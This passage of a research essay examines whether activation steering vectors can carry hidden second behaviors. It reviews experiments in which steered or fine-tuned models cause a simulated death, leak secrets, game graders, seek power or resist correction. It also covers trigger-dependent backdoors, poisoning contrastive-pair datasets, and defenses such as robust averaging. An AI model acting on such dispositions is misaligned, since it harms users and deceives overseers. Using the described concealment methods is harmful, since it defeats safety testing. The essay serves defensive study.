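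If the general direction is a shortcut, an adapter with more capacity should rely on it less. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 1.3% at rank 64, and to about 0.3% when they trained all the weights. A steering vector has even less capacity than a rank-1 adapter because its strength can't vary with the text. Dunefsky and a commenter on his post agreed that this limited capacity may be why one example was enough for a vector, while fine-tuning needs many varied ones. A fine-tuned model can memorize a few examples, which a vector has little capacity to do.

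The pattern has exceptions. Drake and Eberstadt's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed little misalignment at any rank. Training all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on openly harmful medical advice still produced about 22% misalignment. The higher-rank adapters also fitted the data better, and each rank had only one training run, so rank may not be the only cause.

The explanation also requires the general direction to exist before training. Nadaf looked for it in an untouched Qwen2.5-14B by running the same text through the model twice, first after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after describing the same speaker as careful. The differences between the two runs lay in similar directions across four unrelated topics. Adding these directions to the model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4% while the text stayed coherent,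 whereas adding a random vector of equal length had no effect. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice prevented broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the bad advice. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a model can learn the bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned.

Similar directions exist in other models. In GPT-4o, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature for a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This is one of the few results here from a large commercial model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with single features and got up to 62% misaligned answers. The web texts most closely linked to those features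 were often stories about villains and domination.

### What happens when the task is harmless

In most of these experiments, the narrow task was itself harmful, such as writing malicious code or giving dangerous medical advice, so it had an obvious connection to a malicious character. Dunefsky saw no sign of the effect with less obviously malicious code, though he suspected that his model was too weak to recognize it as malicious. These experiments therefore don't show that a vector for an ordinary style with no such obvious connection, such as a formal tone or JSON formatting, would change a model's character.

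Fine-tuning can change a model's general character even without harmful data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. In a second experiment, they trained the model on one false news fact at a time. The more strongly the model still represented the true fact afterward, the more misaligned it was. The misalignment may therefore come from training a model to assert what it represents as false. A steering vector fitted to false answers might behave differently from fine-tuning.

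The closest example in steering itself is a 2026 LessWrong post, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*. The researchers used 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one said a script would grade the answer and the other said a person would. The researchers averaged the differences in Qwen3.6-27B's activations between the paired prompts to get a steering vector. Steering toward grading by a script made the model more willing to cause a man's death in a simulated workplace and to leak company secrets. The steered model also killed more and sought more power in text adventure games, and gave more answers it knew to be false.

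The model behaved worse in some ways and better in others. It deceived and manipulated less in the games and behaved slightly better in a blackmail scenario. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell slightly with both directions, but their coding scores did not differ significantly, and the researchers found no clear effect on refusals of harmful requests. These last two results matter more for concealment, because a user who checked only coding and refusals could easily miss the other changes.

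A commenter replicated much of this and pointed out that the paired notes differ in both the grader and the standard, since the script checks whether an answer is correct while the person judges how good it is. The commenter wrote notes for all four combinations of grader and standard, computed one vector for the grader and another for the standard, and removed the overlap between them. The table shows the results of light steering along each vector, first toward the human grader (or overall quality) and then toward the machine grader (or correctness). The last column is the gap between an answer's score under a stated grading rule and its general quality, so a larger gap means more gaming of the rule.

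| Vector | Caused the death | Leaked secrets | Gaming gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 13 → 23 |
| Grader only | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 |
| Standard only | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 18 → 15 |
| Random, same length | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 18 → 17 |

Harmful actions were associated with the standard and gaming with the grader, so the original vector seems to combine at least two effects. Its cosines with the vectors for "ruthless" and "exploit loopholes" were at most 0.02, and comparing it with those obvious candidates would therefore have given no warning. At three times the strength, the random vector also shifted the rates of harmful actions in two scenarios by 18 and 46 points, so only the light-steering results are reliable for those scenarios. The post's finding about Machiavellian traits did not replicate, as the model scored 34 both with the original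 vector and without steering.

The researchers interpret their results as a shift between personas that the model learned for different training settings. Commenters offered simpler explanations. One was that the model associates humans with good conduct, so subtracting "human" brings out bad conduct. The researchers tested this by building a vector from prompts with the human-grader note and prompts with no note. Steering away from the human side of that vector did not increase the harmful actions, which counts against this explanation. Another commenter suggested that grading by a script implies a game with nothing at stake, and proposed keeping the automated grader but adding that the answers affect real people. If the harmful actions then disappeared, the vector would be changing what the model treats as real more than how it is disposed to act.

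## Can a fixed vector stay silent until a cue appears?

A second behavior might not show up even in a reasonably long test, although the program adds the same steering vector whether the user asks for a cover letter or for instructions to build a weapon. The vector may affect the model on every input, but the test may not give the behavior an occasion to appear. Alternatively, the later layers may react to the vector only when a cue is present.

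### No occasion to show

Suppose the formal-tone vector divides the odds of refusal by 20 on every request. If the unsteered model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, the odds are 19 to 1. Steering lowers them to 0.95 to 1, so the model refuses about 49%. If the unsteered model refuses one harmless request in 1,000, steering lowers that to about one in 20,000. The odds fall by the same factor in both cases, but nobody who reads answers to harmless requests will notice the change.

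Refusal vectors are a real example of fixed vectors whose effect depends on the request. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) subtracted refusal vectors from the activations of three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models then answered 80 to 85% of harmful requests. The same subtraction removes hardly any refusals of harmless requests, because the models already answer those without steering.

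The vector is silent only in the text that the model writes. In the example, the model's probabilities on a harmless request would show the chance of a refusal falling twentyfold, although the model would almost never have refused anyway. The cue is also a whole category of requests, so a tester can easily include some of them.

### A reaction that needs the cue

A narrower cue, such as one particular phrase, requires the later layers to treat the vector differently when the phrase is present. They can do so because they are not linear. Imagine a unit in a later MLP that computes

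ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

where a is 1 if the activation contains a trace of the cue and b is 1 if it contains the steering vector. With only one of them present, the sum is −0.5 and the unit stays at 0. With both, its output is 0.5. If the following layers respond to that output by weakening refusal, the vector weakens refusal only after the cue.

The model must already contain such a unit, because steering does not change the weights. An MLP also processes each token separately, so attention must first carry information about the cue to the token where the unit operates.

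A simple calculation separates a cue-dependent effect from a behavior that merely has no occasion to show. Let s be the log-odds of the behavior, the logarithm of its odds. The interaction between the vector and the cue is

[s(cue, vector) − s(cue, no vector)] − [s(no cue, vector) − s(no cue, no vector)]

In the refusal example, the cue is a harmful request. Steering lowers the log-odds of refusal by log 20, or about 3, on both harmful and harmless requests, so the interaction is 0. The interaction would be large for a vector that weakened refusal only after a particular phrase.

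### The experiment on Gemma 3

The most direct evidence that one vector can produce cue-dependent behavior comes from a variant of Wang, Engels and colleagues' task, in which a model chooses between a risky and a safe option. An earlier write-up of the project, *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness*, gives an example where the choice is between posting a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and posting one that will get either 1,000 or none. The model answers with a single letter.

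For the backdoor version, the researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option when a cue was present and the safe one otherwise. The cues were particular system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers first trained an adapter, then replaced it with a single vector. They always added the vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the cue was present.

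With the vector, the model's accuracy was close to 100% on questions of the same kind that it had not seen in training. Always pushing toward risk would have made the model wrong on questions without the cue, and always pushing toward safety would have made it wrong on questions with the cue, so the fixed vector's effect must have depended on the cue.

Even without the cue, however, this vector changed the model's behavior by making it choose the safe option. The earlier write-up describes a second attempt, in which the team trained the model to take risks after the cue and otherwise behave as it had before training. This target is much closer to a hidden behavior, but validation accuracy was "much worse". It is unclear from the write-up whether this result came from an adapter or a vector. The target may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to silence, since without the cue the model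 had to match its original preference on every question instead of always choosing the same kind of option.

The added change may not have been perfectly constant either. Wang and colleagues added the vector to an MLP's output, just before a normalization step that rescales that output on its way into the residual stream. The input therefore partly determined how much of the vector reached the stream. They don't report how much this varied.

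### How attention could produce the condition

Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector works by changing what the last token attends to. An attention head computes a query q from the activation at the current token, and a key k and a value from the activation at each token it can read. The match between the query and a token's key determines how much of that token's value the head copies to the current position. The score for token j is

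s_j = q·k_j / √d

where d is the number of dimensions in the head. The head then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score.

The query is a matrix W_Q times the activation h. Adding v to h therefore adds W_Q v to the query, and each score shifts by

(W_Q v)·k_j / √d

(This leaves out the normalization before attention.) The vector is the same for every input, but the keys are not, so the shifts can differ. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, a study of steering inside attention heads, derived the effect on any two tokens i and j. The ratio of their weights is multiplied by

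exp((W_Q v)·(k_i − k_j) / √d)

If every score rises by the same amount, the ratios between the attention weights stay the same, so attention does not change. For the vector to affect attention only after the cue appears, W_Q v must therefore match all the ordinary keys about equally well and the cue's key better.

Ten tokens with equal scores, one of which is the cue, each have a weight of 0.10. If the vector raises the cue's score by 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the cue's weight becomes 20.1 / (20.1 + 9), or about 0.69, because e³ is about 20.1. Each of the other weights falls to about 0.03. If an ordinary word replaces the cue, no score changes and all ten weights stay at 0.10.

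The effect then depends on what the head copies from the cue. If the cue's value contains one unit of a signal that favors the risky option, the head passes on 0.10 units without the vector and 0.69 with it. The vector doesn't need to point toward risk, because the signal comes from the cue. But the vector can't give an arbitrary phrase an arbitrary effect through this route, because the phrase must already carry something that the later layers can turn into the behavior.

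The same arithmetic suggests that the vector may not stay fully silent without the cue. In a ten-token prompt, a word that resembles the cue, and whose score rises by 1 instead of 3, would get a weight of 0.23, which could bring out a weaker form of the behavior. A longer prompt reduces the cue's weight. Among 1,000 tokens with equal scores, a shift of 3 raises it only from 0.001 to 0.02, and reaching 0.69 would take a shift of about 7.7.

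Real attention is also spread very unevenly across tokens. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik found that, in prompts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. A cue outside that group would need a larger shift to compete with those tokens.

The formulas describe a change to the query alone. A vector added to the residual stream also changes keys, values and the inputs to the MLPs, and Luo and colleagues stress that its effect does not reduce to one term. Torop and colleagues showed that adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged. Adding the same vector to every value adds a constant to the head's output, because the attention weights always sum to 1. Conditional behavior is therefore more likely to come from the changes to queries and MLP inputs than from the direct changes to keys or values.

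### What the patching experiment supports

To test the attention explanation, Wang and colleagues ran Gemma with and without the vector. They copied the last token's queries from the unsteered run into the steered one, from a chosen layer through the last. When they restored the original queries in all the later layers, the cue no longer had its effect, so the changed queries are necessary for the behavior. The experiment doesn't show that the changed queries are sufficient, or that the cue's value carries a signal for risk, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

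A rough control from Cheng and colleagues suggests that restoring the queries would not ruin every kind of steering. When they kept all attention weights as they were without steering, refusal steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average, compared with 64% when they held the value vectors fixed instead. Ordinary refusal vectors thus seem to need little redirection of attention, while the vector trained on a cue depended on it. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different models, tasks and ways of freezing attention.

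Changing only the queries can affect behavior. Torop and colleagues steered the queries of Llama-3.1-8B and raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 72% to 84.4%, while steering the values raised it to 79%. Steering the values worked better on open questions, where it raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 46.1% to 83.1%, compared with 65.8% for queries. Torop and colleagues suggest that steering queries works well on multiple choice because the prompt already contains both answers, so attention only has to pick one out.

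The Gemma task is also multiple choice, with both options in the prompt and a one-letter answer. Making the model write a long harmful answer after a cue is harder, and this experiment gives little reason to expect a vector to do that equally well.

The result also did not generalize as Wang and colleagues had hoped. When asked whether they had a backdoor, the steered models did worse than the original model. The adapters failed the same test, so this failure does not show a weakness specific to vectors. But the success is limited to one model, one task and questions much like those in the training data.

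### Backdoors trained into the weights

Cue-dependent behavior is much better established in models with modified weights. A backdoor is a behavior that training attaches to a cue, usually called a trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave helpfully in normal use and harmfully after a trigger, and called them sleeper agents. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived both training on human feedback and adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to bring out bad behavior.

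Later work makes backdoors look less permanent. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an Alignment Forum post, researchers built their own sleeper agents from Llama models. They trained two of them, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, to talk like pirates, and this removed the backdoor without much loss of ability. The researchers don't dispute the original results, but they predict that the same training would have removed the backdoor from the original models too.

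A backdoor can also arise when nobody chose a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual open questions were misaligned. That rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code data. They also fine-tuned a model on recipes for poisonous fish dishes mixed with safe recipes for other food. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

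Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that training on clean data can even make a behavior depend on a cue. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When the training data also included 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on no other prompts.

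They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose that training tries to predict German from two features:

German = a × (the task is a number list) + b × (the user is Michael)

In the first set of lists, the task, Michael and German values are always 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 will fit. According to Clarke and colleagues, training then ties German mostly to the task, and the behavior doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. In the added lists, the task value is 1 but the Michael and German values are 0, so a must be 0 and b must therefore be 1.

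Both studies changed weights, but the regression argument should also apply to training a vector. Examples with the cue demonstrate the behavior, and examples without it penalize a vector that produces the behavior everywhere. The training set for the Gemma vector contained both kinds of example. Averaging contrastive pairs applies no such penalty, so a cue-dependent vector seems more likely to come from training than from averaging, whether by accident or because someone planted the behavior.

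### Switching on a backdoor or creating one

A single direction can represent a backdoor in an image model. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied 33 image classifiers that other researchers had trained to give a fixed wrong label whenever an image contained a trigger, such as a small patch. They computed a mean-difference direction from pairs of images with and without the trigger. Adding this direction at every position made the classifiers give the wrong label to 93.7% of clean images. Removing it from the weights cut the trigger's success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

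Karayalçin and colleagues had to know the trigger to compute the direction, but a user checking an unfamiliar model would not know it. Disabling one known trigger may also leave the backdoor in place. Abad, Franch and colleagues report in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) that other patterns could still activate backdoors in image classifiers more than 90% of the time after defenses had reduced the original trigger's success to chance.

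In a parallel case in language models, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports fine-tuning backdoors into the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and then detecting them by training steering vectors on a single prompt without the trigger.

In the image classifiers, the weights already connect the trigger to the wrong label. The direction represents the trigger's presence, so adding it has the same effect as the trigger itself. These results therefore don't confirm that a steering vector can carry a backdoor. To create a backdoor in a clean model, a vector would have to do nothing until the trigger appears.

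| | Direction that represents an existing backdoor | Direction that creates a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | Behavior appears | Nothing |
| Vector only | Behavior appears | Nothing |
| Trigger and vector | Behavior appears | Behavior appears |

The first column is a logical "or" and the second is a logical "and". A user who adds the first kind of direction will see the behavior on ordinary inputs, so it hides the behavior poorly. A direction of the second kind could pass thousands of ordinary tests. Inspecting the model's weights would not reveal it either, because the model has no backdoor until someone loads the vector. The Gemma vector is closest to the second column, but it also pushed the model toward safe choices when the trigger was absent.

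Some effects need both a vector and particular weights. Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try something else. Ward, Lin and colleagues (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025) computed a vector for this backtracking from the activations of a base model that had not had reasoning training. The vector caused backtracking when added to the reasoning model made from that base model, but not when added to the base model itself. They also report that the vector does more than directly raise the probability of words like "wait". Testing the vector only on the base model would not have revealed its effect after further training.

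## Has a second behavior been put into a direction on purpose?

Researchers have deliberately put second behaviors into steering vectors, though apparently only in laboratories. An averaged vector depends entirely on its contrastive pairs, so someone who supplies some of the pairs can change the vector without touching the model or the steering program. The most detailed study, *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), corrupts these pairs. It measures how many bad pairs can be included before the vector's declared behavior degrades, and what else they add to the vector.

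Ready-made pairs are easy to find. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a web page by one of the study's co-authors, lists three sets that anyone can download. One contains 1,000 pairs of formal and informal answers, which is what someone making a formal-tone vector would look for.

### Three ways to spoil a dataset

Anderson and colleagues used chat versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They took six behaviors from public test sets made by Anthropic: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and incorrigibility, which means resisting changes to one's goals. Each behavior had 1,000 pairs, 800 for making the vector and 200 for testing it. They chose the steering strength using the clean vector and kept it fixed while they corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in one of three ways:

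- **Random:** they replaced the texts with strings of random characters of similar length.
- **Mislabeled:** they swapped the two texts in a pair, so the text with the trait counted as the one without it.
- **Coordinated:** they replaced the pairs with pairs for one of the other five behaviors.

Every test question had two possible answers, and the score was the model's logit for the answer that shows the behavior minus its logit for the other answer. Random text hardly affected steering. Swapped labels clearly weakened it for most behaviors, but only when more than about 20% of pairs were swapped. Coordinated corruption had the strongest effect and could also add the injected behavior. Overall, the declared behavior mostly withstood 10 to 20% of bad pairs.

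### The arithmetic of a mixture

The difference between the three kinds of corruption follows from how averages work. Let a be the clean vector, b the vector that the bad pairs would give on their own, and p the share of bad pairs. On average, the mixed dataset gives

v = (1 − p)a + pb

With random strings, neither text in a pair has the trait, so b is close to zero and v is about (1 − p)a. The vector gets shorter but points the same way. With swapped labels, b is −a, so v is (1 − 2p)a. The vector keeps 60% of its length at 20% corruption and only 20% at 40% corruption. Consistent with this, Anderson and colleagues found that both kinds of corruption shortened the vector and barely turned it, and that swapping shortened it more. Raising the steering strength would undo most of the damage.

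Coordinated corruption is different because b points in a different direction. Suppose the declared direction a and the second direction b are perpendicular and both have length 1. With 30% bad pairs, v is 0.7a + 0.3b, which has length √(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.76. Its cosine similarity is 0.7/0.76 ≈ 0.92 with a and 0.3/0.76 ≈ 0.39 with b.

| Share of bad pairs | Cosine with declared direction | Cosine with second direction | Second push once the declared push is back to 1 |
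|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The last column covers the case where a user notices that steering has weakened and raises the strength to compensate. Raising it restores the declared behavior but also strengthens the second one.

A vector computed from a mixture with 20% bad pairs is only 14° away from the clean vector. In a preliminary experiment, Anderson and colleagues turned vectors by adding artificial activations instead of texts. They found that steering still worked at moderate angles, though results varied a lot between runs. Steering's tolerance for sloppy data therefore also lets a vector keep working with a second behavior mixed in.

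A bad share of 10 to 20% isn't necessarily safe. If b were twice as long as a, 20% of bad pairs would give a cosine of 0.45 with the second direction, which is higher than the table's value for 30%. Collecting more pairs doesn't help either if the bad share stays the same. When Anderson and colleagues repeated some of the tests with about 8,000 training pairs, the results varied less between runs, but corruption still had a meaningful effect.

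### Related and opposed behaviors

The six behaviors are not perpendicular to one another. In the Llama model, the clean vector for coordinating with other AIs has a cosine of 0.80 with the one for seeking power and −0.67 with the one for incorrigibility. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, replacing a share p of the pairs raises the push along the second direction by

p(1 − c)

and lowers the push along the declared direction by the same amount. Opposed behaviors therefore change much more than related ones. The table applies this formula to three pairs of behaviors at 30% corruption. The cosines are measured, but the pushes are calculated and assume vectors of equal length.

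| Declared behavior | Injected behavior | Cosine | Declared push | Injected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with AIs | Seeking power | 0.80 | 1 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.86 |
| Immediate rewards | Seeking power | −0.12 | 1 → 0.66 | −0.12 → 0.22 |
| Coordinating with AIs | Incorrigibility | −0.67 | 1 → 0.50 | −0.67 → −0.17 |

For related behaviors, Anderson and colleagues found smaller and less consistent changes, and in several cases the bad pairs improved steering toward the declared behavior. They suspect that a wider set of related examples generalizes better. I would worry more about the clean vector here, because it already pushes toward power seeking 80% as hard as a vector made for that purpose. The overlap appeared again in a follow-up by much of the same team, *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), where the vectors for power seeking and coordination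 had a cosine of 0.87.

With opposed behaviors, the declared behavior weakened and the score for the injected one rose, as the formula predicts. That score may still be no higher than it is without steering, because the clean coordination vector pushes against incorrigibility. By this arithmetic, about 40% of the pairs must be bad before that push reaches zero. Below that share, the corruption mainly weakens the push.

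This may help explain an exception. In Mistral and OLMo, mixing incorrigibility pairs into the coordination data weakened coordination but did not raise incorrigibility. Anderson and colleagues think models differ in the range of directions that steer them successfully. They also mention that all three models readily accept correction without steering, especially the two larger ones. If Mistral and OLMo already accept correction nearly as much as they can, weakening a push toward it would change little.

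The middle row of the table comes closest to a concealed behavior. The clean vector is almost unrelated to power seeking, while the corrupted vector steers the model toward it and keeps about two-thirds of its declared effect.

### Would the usual checks reveal it?

Anderson and colleagues warn that the added trait "may go unnoticed", because steering toward the main one doesn't change dramatically. A general-knowledge test wouldn't reveal the corruption either, since corrupted pairs had little effect on scores in their short, 100-question test. Vector length is also a poor warning sign, because the 70/30 mixture of perpendicular vectors is only 24% shorter than a clean vector.

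Reading the training pairs would be a much better check. At 30% corruption, 240 of the 800 pairs are about a different subject, so anyone who looked at a few dozen would probably see that something was wrong. But this check isn't possible for someone who downloads only the finished vector.

The experiment only partly shows how the second behavior would look in ordinary use. The main score measures which of two answers the model prefers, not what it writes in a free-form answer. When Anderson and colleagues removed the answer choices and had another model judge the free-form answers, the results broadly agreed with the main score but were noisier. They didn't test refusal or look for behavior that depends on a cue.

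Attempts to openly steer two traits at once have had mixed results. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, the merged vectors had a substantial effect in the intended direction only for myopia, the preference for short-term rewards. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), applying two vectors together reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated the other.

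*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reports more success on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The sum of its vectors for power seeking and wealth seeking still steered both behaviors. That pair is an easy case because the behaviors are closely related (their vectors had a cosine of 0.77 in Anderson and colleagues' Llama model). But summing the vectors also worked for a less obviously related pair, hallucination and accepting changes that would make the model less helpful, honest and harmless.

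These difficulties matter less for a hidden behavior, which doesn't need to be as strong as the declared one.

### Averages that resist bad data

Bad pairs affect the vector through the average, so one defense is to compute the average differently. An ordinary mean gives every text the same weight, and a single extreme value can move it a long way. Robust mean estimation limits the influence of unusual values, typically in three steps:

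1. Find a rough center. One way is to split the activations into ten groups, average each group, and take the median of the ten averages in every dimension.
2. Measure how far each activation lies from this center, and reduce the weight of the most distant ones or drop them.
3. Average again.

Suppose five activations have the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 30 in one dimension. Their mean is 14. If the rough center is the median, 10, then 30 is the farthest value from it, and the mean of the other four is 10.

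The method that worked best for steering comes from *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (Lee and Valiant, 2022). It sets aside a chosen number of the most distant points and averages the others. Anderson and colleagues describe a softer version, which reduces a point's weight according to its distance. They applied it separately to the texts with the trait and the texts without it, then subtracted the two results as usual.

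The resulting vector steered as well as one made only from clean pairs when the data contained up to 30% random text. It did nearly as well with mislabeled pairs, except when they made up 40% of the data. When the injected behavior opposed the declared one, the vector kept most of the declared effect and excluded most of the injected one. On clean datasets, the method barely weakened steering.

These successes are purely empirical. Lee and Valiant designed their method for data that naturally contain extreme values, not for data that someone has tampered with. Their mathematical guarantee also requires billions of samples, partly because they did not try to minimize the constants, whereas a steering dataset has hundreds or thousands.

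The method can fail because it judges a point only by its distance from the center, as Anderson and Phillips (2025) explain in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. If activations vary by about 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation lies √4,096, or 64, from the mean. A tight cluster of bad points at that distance doesn't stand out, but it moves the mean by 6.4 if it makes up 10% of the data. On simulated data of this kind, a simplified Lee–Valiant estimator did no better than the ordinary mean and seemed to do worse when corruption was high.

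The simplified estimator did much better in a test with real language data. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and replaced up to 45% of them with sentences in which it means an area of study. They then tried to recover the average representation of the farmland sense in four small language models. The estimator came close in three models and was still more accurate than the ordinary mean in the fourth.

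Related behaviors are harder to separate than two senses of a word because their activations overlap. When Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking data, the estimator misclassified wealth-seeking activations as outliers, and the resulting vector pointed more toward power seeking than the ordinary average did. In other related cases, the estimator usually reduced the injected behavior but sometimes weakened the declared one too.

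Other robust methods did worse on steering data. Quantum entropy scoring looks for directions in which the data vary suspiciously much. It was the best method overall in Anderson and Phillips' study, where it recovered the farmland sense of "field" almost perfectly, but it often found no outliers in the steering data. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the data and the shortage of examples relative to dimensions. But the shortage can't be the whole reason, because the robust estimators still fell short with 8,000 pairs.

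Many of these methods also need an estimate of how much of the data is bad. Anderson and Phillips usually supplied the true share, which a user would not know, but they found that the best methods also work with an overestimate. Robust averaging doesn't help when most of the texts share the unwanted pattern, as in the skewed datasets where 90% shared one topic. To address this, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* proposes filtering out variation unrelated to the concept. On the skewed sets, this gave a steering score of 0.543, close to the 0.565 that ordinary averaging achieved on the natural sets. Both approaches need the original texts, so neither can repair a vector supplied without them.

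### Shared files and real use

Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed on two families of small open models that a shared vector can keep its advertised effect on harmless prompts and still weaken refusals. Removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction undid most of the harm. This result is closer to the formal-tone vector that hides a loss of refusals than the mixed datasets are, because the advertised behavior survives and the second one matters for safety. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Ahlers and colleagues, describes a comparable risk in shared sparse autoencoders, which have far more parameters than a single vector. The paper demonstrates the risk with a harmless "Hello World" command.

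All of these are laboratory demonstrations on public models. No one appears to have publicly reported a planted behavior in a steering vector that people were using. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since few people share vectors and fewer test them for second behaviors.

The nearest real case involves ordinary malware. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, published by the security company HiddenLayer in May 2026, reported a copycat of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. The copycat had a similar name and an almost identical description, and it included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. It was among the site's top trending repositories, with more than 200,000 downloads, before Hugging Face removed it. Security software can scan such a repository for malicious code, but it would find none in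 a steering vector, which is only a list of numbers.

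## What can be learned by inspecting the vector itself?

Someone who downloads the formal-tone vector also has the model it steers. Before generating any steered text, they can compare the vector with other directions in that model, estimate how the later layers will process it, or try to translate it into words. Some of these methods work only if the user already suspects a particular second behavior.

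### Cosine with known directions

The quickest check is to compute the vector's cosine similarity with directions for worrying behaviors, such as flattery or deception. The user needs a direction for each behavior, made for the same model and layer.

Studies disagree about whether a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicts weakened refusals. Ong and colleagues found that cosine is a poor guide to side effects in general. They used the cosines between their vectors to predict the cross-effect matrix, each time leaving out the behavior they were predicting. Raw cosine explained 6% of the variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. The best variant explained 23% and used whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary about equally in every direction. But whitening helped only on the Gemma models and made the predictions slightly worse on Qwen, so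 a user can't tell which version to trust without measuring the side effects first.

Cosine similarity is the same whichever of two behaviors is steered, but the side effects often differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. In 18 to 26% of the pairs of behaviors that significantly affect each other, the two effects have opposite signs. Nearly all of these results held when Ong and colleagues tested the pairs individually.

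No symmetric measure can correctly predict both effects in such a pair. It gives a single number for both effects, because f(v₁, v₂) always equals f(v₂, v₁). The sign of that number predicts whether each vector strengthens or weakens the other behavior, so it must be wrong for one of them. Still, a symmetric measure that made no other mistakes would get 87 to 91% of the signs right across all the pairs, so asymmetry can't be the main reason cosine does so badly. Cosine also doesn't account for what the later layers do to the vector.

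A high cosine between the formal-tone vector and a flattery direction, such as 0.5, is a reason to test for flattery. A low cosine is much less informative, because very different directions can produce the same behavior, as Jacob G-W's 800 code-writing vectors did.

### Forecasting what the later layers will do

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that takes the later layers into account:

1. Collect 1,300 to 2,000 answers from the unsteered model. Record the activations at the steering layer and at a second layer four or five layers later, and have a judge model score each answer on all 67 behaviors.
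2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behavior, fit a probe r, a list of weights that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
4. Multiply the steering vector v by W to estimate what it will become at the later layer, then take the dot product with each probe.

The predicted effect is

⟨Wv, r⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Its sign predicts whether the behavior will increase or decrease, and its size helps rank the side effects.

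Suppose activations have only two numbers, the formality vector is (1, 0) and the refusal vector is (0, 1). To keep things simple, let each behavior's probe equal its vector. The cosine between the two vectors is 0, so a cosine check predicts no effect in either direction. Now suppose that W turns any activation (x, y) into

(x + 0.3y, −0.5x + y)

The formality vector becomes (1, −0.5), and its dot product with the refusal probe is −0.5, so it should weaken refusal. The refusal vector becomes (0.3, 1), and its dot product with the formality probe is 0.3, so it should make the text more formal. Unlike cosine similarity, this forecast can therefore give the two effects opposite signs.

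The table shows how well each method ranked the side effects of a vector it had not seen. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one about 0.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
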